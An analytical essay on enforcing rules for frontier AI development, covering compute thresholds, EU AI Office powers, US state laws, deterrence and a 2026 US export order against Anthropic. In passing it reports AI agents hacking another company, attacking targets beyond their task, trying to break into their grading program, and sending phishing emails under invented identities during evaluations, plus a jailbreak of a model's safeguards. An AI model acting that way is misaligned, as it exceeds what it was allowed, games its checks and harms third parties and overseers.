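# Unequal enforcement and attribution in the regulation of high-risk AI development

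## Rules for high-risk AI development and the steps that enforce them

High-risk AI development means training or substantially modifying the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the first American state law on such models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

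The definition covers a model's development and storage as well as its use, so a model can legally count as dangerous before any customer uses it. Recent events make that sensible. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 AI agents from the developer OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and reports similar though less severe incidents there.

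The EU's AI Act has a category called "high-risk AI systems", which is something else. It sorts systems by what people use them for, such as hiring, schooling or credit, and also takes in systems inside regulated products like medical devices. A program that ranks job applicants can fall into it while running on a laptop. Colorado's legislators took the same approach in 2024, and the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) contrasts their act with the newer state laws, which pick out developers by the computing power they use. (Colorado replaced its act with a lighter one in May 2026.)

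### The actors

A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Frontier developers depend on a very small number of chip makers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Developers often rent chips from compute providers, which own AI chips and sell time on them. Other people may later modify a model, with or without the developer's involvement.

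A host state has legal and physical power over a developer or the data centres it uses, so its officials can demand records, send inspectors or, as a last resort, cut off the electricity. A developer with offices in one country and rented chips in another has two host states, which may disagree about what it should be allowed to do. Every other state is exposed to the same model but cannot take any of these steps directly.

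### Compute, weights and thresholds

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run a model. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

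A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 96 days. Each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a real run gets 40% of that, the 30,000 chips together perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The H100 dates from 2022, but analysts still use it as a unit, stating the capacity of newer chips in "H100-equivalents". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months as large-scale, a working definition that this run would meet.

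California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under it by relabeling the last stage of training. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) puts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ in mid-2026, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

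Regulating compute is more practical than examining the model itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques for reading a model's inner workings too weak to prove much to an outsider. Frontier training needs a great many chips, which inspectors can count, and the buildings that house them are conspicuous. Suppliers can also withhold chips, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm in the same way.

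FLOP measure the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. California's legislators seem to have known this. They wrote in the statute that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and they told a state agency to review the definitions every year. The agency must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify which models the law covers. Baker and colleagues make the more general point that proving compliance with a technical rule does not show whether the rule addresses the risk that prompted it.

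Weights matter because they are a file that can be copied. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight model. No authority can count the copies afterwards, let alone recall them.

### From rule to consequence

A rule on AI development binds anyone only if four steps follow it, in order: detection, attribution, a finding and a consequence. An invented example shows what each step involves.

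Country A requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Marlow, a developer headquartered in A, does not apply for one. It sets up a subsidiary in country C, which rents 30,000 chips for four months from a compute provider in country B.

Enforcement depends first on what the rule covers. If A's legislators required a licence only for training "within A", Marlow has not broken the rule, whatever investigators later discover.

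Suppose the rule is drafted better, so that the duty still applies to the company abroad. A's regulator must still detect a breach, which means learning that one has probably occurred, whoever committed it. A data centre of that size draws tens of megawatts, so the regulator may well know that the building exists, but that doesn't tell it what the chips computed in March. The provider has some idea, but B's law doesn't require it to tell A, so a case begins only if someone at Marlow or the provider talks.

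If an employee of the provider talks, the regulator learns of the breach but still can't tell who committed it. The contract names the subsidiary in C, whose only listed director is a lawyer with forty other companies. The regulator lacks attribution, which means establishing, to a stated standard of proof, which party is responsible for an activity.

Leaked emails then connect the run to Marlow's engineers. Marlow replies that the emails are forgeries and that the subsidiary was working for a client. Enforcement now requires a finding, which means that a body with the authority to settle the dispute weighs the evidence and decides that Marlow broke the rule. If no body can make a finding that Marlow or country B has to respect, the claim against Marlow remains an accusation.

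Finally, a rule needs an enforceable consequence that comes early enough to make a difference. Suppose a court in A rules against Marlow. The fine may be less than Marlow earns from the model in a week, Marlow may have moved its money to C, or it may have published the weights the day before the judgment.

If any one step fails, Marlow goes unpunished, however well the others work. Suppose the rule is sound and each of the other four steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the ones before it did. The whole sequence then succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). New York and Illinois cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the heaviest duties there fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A 41% chance of a $1 million penalty costs a developer $410,000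 on average, which is less than 0.1% of that revenue. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the deterrent, but probably not enough to make it adequate.

The 80% is also misleading because it averages very different cases. A developer whose offices, staff and chips are all in one well-run host state might face close to 100% at every step. For Marlow, the same uncooperative government in B can block the detection, the evidence and the penalty together. Enforcement capacity is the staff, information, legal powers and leverage that an authority needs to detect a breach and impose a consequence. An enforcement asymmetry exists when a difference in that capacity leaves the same rule binding on some actors and not on others. The asymmetry lets some breaches through and also puts developers who obey at a disadvantage against those who don't have to.

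Verification can shorten the work because it starts from what a party has declared and checks that against the rules the party accepted. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check both that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Marlow's run was undeclared, so checking declarations would not reveal it, however carefully it was done. Baker and colleagues also draw on nuclear non-proliferation, where a regime can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, or treat the refusal as a violation in itself, and under either rule Marlow's silence would count against it.

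The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that would move the check to before the training run. Developers of highly capable models would first notify their host government or an international body, and compute providers would confirm the notification before supplying chips. Marlow's subsidiary would then get no chips in B, provided that B had joined the scheme. But the board lists renting data centres in other jurisdictions as a way around controls that depend on tracing or locating hardware, and Marlow would presumably look for a country D outside the scheme.

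### The rules in December 2026

None of the existing binding rules amounts to country A's licence. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training content, and providers of the most advanced ones must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California's law is in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but their success is disputed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)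 describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China. Federal oversight of development otherwise rests on an accord that company heads signed with President Trump in September, which Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would cover only developers above 10²⁶ operations, and its sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). There are even fewer rules between countries. The US and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no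 treaty lets inspectors from one country examine training runs in another.

### What a slowdown would require

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, because those tools do not yet exist. The statement is often described as a call to slow down, which is not quite right. The signatories reasoned that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If that is correct, a limit on pace is worth accepting only if a rival's breach would be detected and penalized.

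Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In the first step of the plan, each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, which Amodei calls the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, whose compliance Amodei warns would be hard to verify. Days earlier, the sponsors of the three state laws had taken a similar view in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), urging the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify.

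Amodei's November proposals make the need for people inside the company clearer. One is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop a more advanced successor, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). Enforcing it requires knowing when the model became usable and when it first worked on the next one. Both dates are recorded in the company's internal logs. Unlike Marlow's training run, which filled a building and drew power, a breach of the waiting period might leave no trace outside the company.

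Access may not be enough either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Mowshowitz also thinks that developers' early arrangements with embedded evaluators have already fallen short of employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

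Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar consider all of these measures too weak and want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. A ban needs the same sequence of enforcement steps as a speed limit but depends more on those steps working. A developer that cheats undetected gains some months on its rivals under a speed limit, but under a ban it would be the only one with the technology.

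## Regulators and the companies they oversee

Marlow's scheme depended on borders, but a regulator can be much weaker than the developer it oversees even when both of them, and the developer's chips, are in one country with honest courts.

Enforcement capacity has several parts, and an authority can be strong in one and very weak in another. Staff and expertise determine whether the authority can spot problems in a training log, and access to information determines whether it has the log. Legal powers matter when a company refuses to cooperate. The regulator may be able to compel an answer, test the model itself or block sales, or it may only be able to repeat its request. Speed matters because developers replace their models every few months, and a three-year case may end with an order about a product no longer in use. The size of the penalty matters because the company will compare it with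 what it gains from the breach.

Strength in one part of a regulator's capacity often achieves nothing until another part improves. For example, the power to demand ten thousand pages of documents is of little use to an office with nobody to read them.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters a breach when

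p × F > G

where p is the probability that the offender ends up paying, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the offender gains from the breach. The condition assumes an offender who weighs gains against costs and is indifferent to risk. That is a rough description of people, but a fairer one of a large company with a legal department.

The EU's AI Act caps fines for a developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion at 3% of turnover, or $900 million. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the expected cost of a breach is at most $90 million, a little more than one day's turnover.

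A breach could easily be worth more than that. The company has sales of $2.5 billion a month. If skipping a safety evaluation let the company release a new model a month early, and the model raised that month's sales by 4%, the breach would bring in $100 million. The real break-even point is higher because sales aren't profit, but 4% is a modest increase to expect from a new flagship model.

To deter a breach worth $500 million, the regulator would need a 56% chance of successfully imposing the maximum fine. If the breach is worth more than $900 million, even a certain fine would not deter it. Becker pointed out that a government can save money on policing by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. A cap on fines limits that option. Once the fine (F) reaches the cap, any further deterrence has to come from a higher probability of imposing it (p), which depends on the regulator's staff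 and information.

Delay weakens the fine further. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $900 million payable in four years is worth about $615 million today, which lowers the expected cost to $61 million. A cap tied to turnover rises as the company grows, though, so delay may not help a fast-growing developer much. A company can also lose customers over a breach, and an order to withdraw a model could cost it far more than any fine. The $90 million therefore estimates the deterrent effect of the fine alone, and the law as a whole deters somewhat more.

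The EU caps these fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap only when turnover exceeds €500 million. A laboratory with billions from investors that gives away its first model and has no revenue would face a maximum fine of €15 million. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, the training run described earlier, which used 30,000 chips for 96 days, would cost about $138 million, so the fine would be a minor item in the laboratory's budget. The same rule can therefore deter an established seller but have little effect on a well-funded newcomer.

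### Harms larger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay what a court awards. Any company would be judgment-proof if it caused enough harm.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its next project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. A $500 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it avoids an expected loss of $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution, because the precaution costs five times what it would save the company.

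The company would skip the precaution even if the courts were certain to find it liable for the full trillion. Doubling the award would change nothing, since the company would already lose everything, and more inspectors after the accident would not help either. The managers might die in the accident or go to prison, which presumably makes them more careful, but they would still be weighing their own loss rather than everyone's.

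Smaller developers become judgment-proof at lower levels of damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at $1 billion of property damage. The largest companies could pay that much, but a start-up with $200 million in the bank could not.

When a developer could not pay for the harm it might cause, regulators can penalize its conduct before any harm occurs. A developer that skips a required evaluation is still solvent at that point, and the fine only has to exceed what it saved by skipping the evaluation. Most duties in the EU and state laws are of this kind, requiring developers to assess, document, publish or report. Legislators can also require insurance, although insurers have finite assets too. For the largest harms, the regulator needs the power to stop the activity, because an order to stop works whether or not the company could pay for the damage. The regulator must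 learn of the danger early enough to issue that order before an accident.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced models have had to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year.

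It gained that power on 2 August 2026. The office's main powers are to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce risks, and impose fines up to the cap (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

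Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can inspect premises and interview staff, but according to Mondaq, that power applies only to AI systems under the office's own supervision, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. If so, the office may be unable to use it to investigate a model that the developer has not yet built into a system.

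The office also prefers dialogue to using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. This makes some sense, because a company that expects a fine has reason to tell the office as little as possible. But a year of dialogue without powers to back it up had not gone especially well. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the law already required. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

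#### Staff

About a quarter of the office works on the most capable models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that a Commission official put the staff at 145 in six teams, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts are close. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the evaluation unit, and Agence Europe reported an answer by the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that 40 out of 140 staff work on AI safety. The counts probably differ because of their dates and who they include as working on safety. The number of frontier company employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement is more than thirty times the number of people in the AI safety team.

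Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives an estimate that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Both figures are judgments about what the work requires, but even half of 150 would be twice the present number of staff.

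The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes the new staff as a team the EU has already rolled out. Soares reports, more cautiously and probably correctly, that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In the meantime, the office can draw on outside advisers, though they can't substitute for officials who work on a case every day. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the office on testing.

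#### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent out requests for information. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and Wright (2026) gives the same date in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but this is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Virkkunen had confirmed they went out that week. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen. She wrote about the enforcement drive on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, and the Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

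Euractiv and Mondaq both describe separate sets of requests from the Commission about copyright and safety. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, mostly because they had not published summaries of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. An unstated number of developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and news reports often mistakenly apply the figure of more than 30 to this group. The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some leading developers got no such request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

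Each document was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. A company that does not answer gets a second request before it risks a fine, Euractiv explains. Lying is riskier than ignoring the first request, because an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can itself be fined. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at 3% of turnover, the same as for a breach of the main duties. A company therefore has little reason to hide a breach behind a false reply, provided that the office can tell that the reply is false.

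On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other companies that summer. Virkkunen said in an interview, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the two developers had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had occurred in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press.

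More than three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Virkkunen still spoke of a formal investigation as a possible next step. The office had the power to request information, and the companies had apparently been cooperating, yet it could not count the incidents. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, some of the missing information was not in anyone's files, and no request for documents would have produced it.

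### American states and the testing institutes

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and New York's enforces the RAISE Act, both by suing in court, so neither state has a regulator that can fine a developer without going to court, as the AI Office can.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general |
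| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Maximum for one violation at a turnover of $30 billion | $900 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

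For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A guaranteed penalty for one violation in California would therefore cost the company no more, on average, than a 0.11% chance of the maximum EU fine. California's attorney general could allege many violations at once, but the maximum for twenty would still be only $20 million.

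With penalties that small, the laws probably have more effect through the records they create than through fines. A developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, and departing from it creates evidence that prosecutors, private plaintiffs, customers and journalists can use. The reporting deadlines also speed up disclosure. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. New York is also setting up an office for frontier developers in its Department of Financial Services, which may in time give the state its own specialists.

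Britain and the United States, by contrast, have built bodies with technical expertise but without a regulator's powers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. By its own count, it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, well over twice the size of the AI safety team in Brussels. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce, does similar work. Both governments set up their institutes to work through voluntary agreements with developers, so neither institute has any power of its own to compel access to a model or fine a developer that refuses.

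The British institute's work in the summer of 2026 suggests what expertise can achieve without those powers. Wright recounts that between 25 and 28 July it ran cyber evaluations in which the agents being tested took 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent invented identities and sent phishing emails to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its network, contained the incident within about an hour and published a report on 4 August.

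The institute published a detailed count a week after the last run, while the AI Office was still asking for one in November. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because the institute was reporting on tests it ran on its own network and had all the evidence from the start. But that access to evidence is also the best argument for a regulator that runs its own tests.

### Whether a regulator can know enough

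Some critics of regulation think no reform will close the gap in knowledge between regulators and AI companies. The evidence about a model starts out inside the company, in training logs, internal messages and versions that are never released, and a regulator can ask only about things it has already heard of. The people best able to interpret the answers mostly work for developers, which pay far more than governments do, and what an official learned two years ago may be out of date. These critics expect regulators either to accept whatever the companies tell them or to make clumsy mistakes.

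Much of this is true of other industries, though. A bank knows its loans better than any supervisor does, but the supervisor only needs to check whether the bank has met particular duties. Similarly, a competent outsider can tell from the records whether a developer ran a given evaluation before a given date. The objection has force when a regulator must decide whether the developer has reduced a model's risks *enough*, which is much harder because it depends on judgment about a technology that the developer's own scientists don't fully understand.

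Outside testing is the most developed response to regulators' reliance on information from companies. The AI Act already requires providers of very capable models to use external experts, and the Commission is building secure test environments to avoid relying on companies' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Outside tests produce evidence that the company did not write, but the tester examines the version that the developer supplies, in the configuration chosen for the test. In the British evaluations, for instance, OpenAI's model ran with its cyber safety filters switched off, which helps show what the model can do but is less useful for predicting what customers will encounter. Testing a finished model also can't establish what the developer knew, or when it first used the model to build the next one.

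Evaluators inside the laboratory could find that out. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed including the September plan's embedded evaluators in federal legislation, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and a government power to block risky training. An embedded evaluator can read the logs, attend meetings where someone proposes postponing a test, and ask engineers about recent failures. Evaluators can therefore learn things a regulator would not have known to ask about, which is where the written questions from Brussels were weakest.

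Whether the arrangement works will depend on how much control the company has over the evaluators. If the company chooses them, pays them and can remove them, they are closer to consultants than inspectors. If they may report only what the company agrees to release, the regulator gains little. Mowshowitz complains that early arrangements have fallen short of employee-like access, which suggests that voluntary versions tend to be weak in these ways. Regulators could copy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed its own resident inspectors at power plants and limits how many years they can stay at one site, so that they don't grow too attached to the people they inspect.

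Better pay would help with the shortage of expertise. Dagens PS blames slow recruitment at the AI Office largely on the EU's rigid salary levels. Raising pay would cost little compared with what is at stake: 150 specialists at $400,000 a year each would cost $60 million a year, and a single maximum fine on the $30 billion company would cover that for 15 years. Governments have made such exceptions before. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can pay above the ordinary civil-service scale. A regulator won't match the shares that developers can offer, especially while OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market, but it can probably attract some people who would rather do public work and currently can't afford to.

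Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its few enforcement staff on the small number of providers with the most capable models. This would cost nothing extra. Thirty-six people covering more than 30 companies is about one per company, whereas covering only six companies would allow six people for each, enough to include a cybersecurity specialist, a biology specialist and someone to review contracts.

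Concentrating oversight on a few companies has its own risks. Dagens PS quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warning against spending every resource on cybersecurity and loss of control because those are in the headlines. She is objecting more to the choice of risks than to the choice of companies, and Touzet also wants attention to dangers that have not yet produced an incident. A more serious problem is that the number of companies may grow. Under one projection mentioned earlier, more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and a regulator that watches six developers would miss most of them.

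Placing evaluators inside a few leading laboratories looks like the best use of scarce staff for now, because it addresses the lack of access. Better pay without access would leave experts reading the same company reports. Neither measure gives regulators information that the company itself lacks, so if developers sometimes lose track of what their own agents do, regulators will also have to require better records.

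### The case against strong powers

A regulator with people inside every laboratory and the authority to block a training run might not use that power well.

One worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The AI Office depends on developers for information and prefers dialogue, and Mätzler describes its approach before August as very cooperative. An agency also has reason to be lenient if it hires from the laboratories and its staff hope to return to them. Capture can also produce strict rules. A large developer can afford auditors and lawyers that would ruin a small one, so it may welcome regulation that keeps rivals out. There is therefore reason to be wary when the head of a leading developer proposes the rules. The usual safeguard is to exempt small companies, as the state laws do by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers. But each exemption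 leaves a gap in coverage, because a small company can train a dangerous model too.

The opposite worry is that a government could abuse its power to stop dangerous models, using it to punish a developer that has offended the president or to give a domestic competitor time to catch up. The Commission has a visible conflict of interest. Virkkunen is responsible for Europe's "technological sovereignty" as well as for enforcing the AI Act, and McNeil describes the enforcement team as part of a strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. Most of the leading developers the Commission oversees are American, so even a well-founded fine will look to some in Washington like protectionism, and the threat of trade retaliation may discourage the Commission from imposing it.

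Refusing to give regulators new powers would not remove this danger, because governments can already use existing ones. Dagens PS reports that American export restrictions halted Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its cyber capabilities. In a dedicated AI law, legislators can at least specify what the government has to prove, how long an order lasts and who can overturn it. In the EU, for example, the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

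Court review takes time, which is a problem if the danger is immediate. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator's order take effect at once but lapse after, say, 30 days unless a judge confirms it. The regulator is unlikely to produce evidence that the model is dangerous in that time unless it already had people inside the company when it gave the order.

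## States that can enforce and states that cannot

A government can give a developer an order that takes effect at once only if it has some power over that developer, and most governments have very little. An enforcement asymmetry between states exists when one government could stop a developer's breach within days, while another, whose people suffer the same harm, could only protest.

The host state has the most direct control over a developer, because its jurisdiction lets it halt a training run partway through. Other states may control an input the developer needs, such as chips, the machines that make them or rented computing power. Withholding an input mostly affects future training, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. A state can also make compliance a condition of selling in its market. Closing the market costs the developer revenue, but the developer can still train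 models and use them internally.

The United States has all three kinds of power. China has jurisdiction over its own developers, a very large home market and most of the world's capacity to process rare earths, a group of metals that electronics and chipmaking equipment depend on. The EU relies mainly on its market. Taiwan's chip factories and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines are very hard to replace. Most other countries have little power of any of these kinds.

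### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Amazon reported this to the US government.

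At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal charges. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

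David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later tested other models on the one vulnerability for which Fable had written attack code, and all of them, including much weaker ones, could write it too.

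Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could then provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), and its foreign employees could use the model again. Fable stayed blocked until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised US officials expanded early access to its most capable future models, and staff to help test them.

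The whole episode took 18 days, whereas the EU's AI Office had by then spent most of a year in dialogue with developers.

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick acted quickly though his legal authority was unclear. He used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

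Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a separate regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain the item.

Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad types a question and receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), point out that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

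The department could respond that access lets a foreign laboratory copy Fable by distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the same regulations allow a comparable kind of copying. Showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the US doesn't count as an export under them, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

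The order was also much wider than its justification. It used a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to impose a ban that covered Canadians and Danes. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and notice procedures that the 2018 act requires, and whether other public models had the same capability.

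In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to use a cyberattack tool. That is a reasonable argument for controlling those answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block them, which was in dispute.

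An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never settle the legal question. Anthropic had not waited for a court to rule. Its headquarters and managers were within reach of American prosecutors. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this gave it another reason to avoid a long fight. A host state can therefore get a company to comply with a doubtful legal argument as well as with a sound one, at least for a few weeks.

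The order's timing suggests that it also influenced companies that received no letter. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with the review but objected to making this kind of review permanent.

### What the order could and could not control

The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Fable had one, since every user reached it through servers that Anthropic controlled, and the shutdown took only hours. But the government wanted to exclude foreigners, and nobody could tell which users were foreign, so the order cut off Americans too.

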